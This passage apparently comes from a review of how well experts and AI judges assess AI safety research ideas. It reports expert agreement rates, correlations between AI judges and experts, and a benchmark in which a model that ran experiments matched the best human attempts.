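Baig and colleagues report that discussion and selecting for strong confidence together raised agreement from 53% to 68%. Without that selection, agreement was slightly lower after discussion than before. Among strongly confident preferences, agreement rose by nine points, but each stage had only 65 to 76 comparisons, so chance could explain much of the rise. Confidence after a discussion may still help in deciding whose judgment to trust.

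The recorded discussions help explain why talking achieved so little. About 37% of disagreements arose because somebody had misread a proposal or didn't know about earlier work, or because the text or the task was unclear. A colleague can often resolve these on the spot. Another 44% arose because the researchers expected different results from a technique or gave different weight to importance, novelty and ease. In those cases neither person can demonstrate the right answer, in Laughlin and Ellis's sense.

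Experts also disagree outside AI safety. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 AI-written research proposals, and their scores correlated at only 0.56. The three best AI judges' scores correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. Comparing judges with an average unfairly favors them, as it did the crowd of laypeople in fact-checking. If the two experts' scores vary equally, the scores of a third expert of the same quality would correlate at about 0.63 with their average, so the AI judges were probably slightly worse than another expert.

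Models do much better when experiments can show whether an idea works. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. They chose a series of experiments, a separate AI agent ran them, and the results determined the score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert attempts while using less than half as much compute for its experiments. It could learn from each result before choosing the next experiment, whereas the judges in *TASTE* had only a proposal's text.

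Parts of a safety review can work the same way. Once a reviewer has thought to ask whether the fire alarm cuts off the generator's fuel, the hospital's staff can test the alarm on a day when no patient depends on the generator, so a committee doesn't need to debate it.
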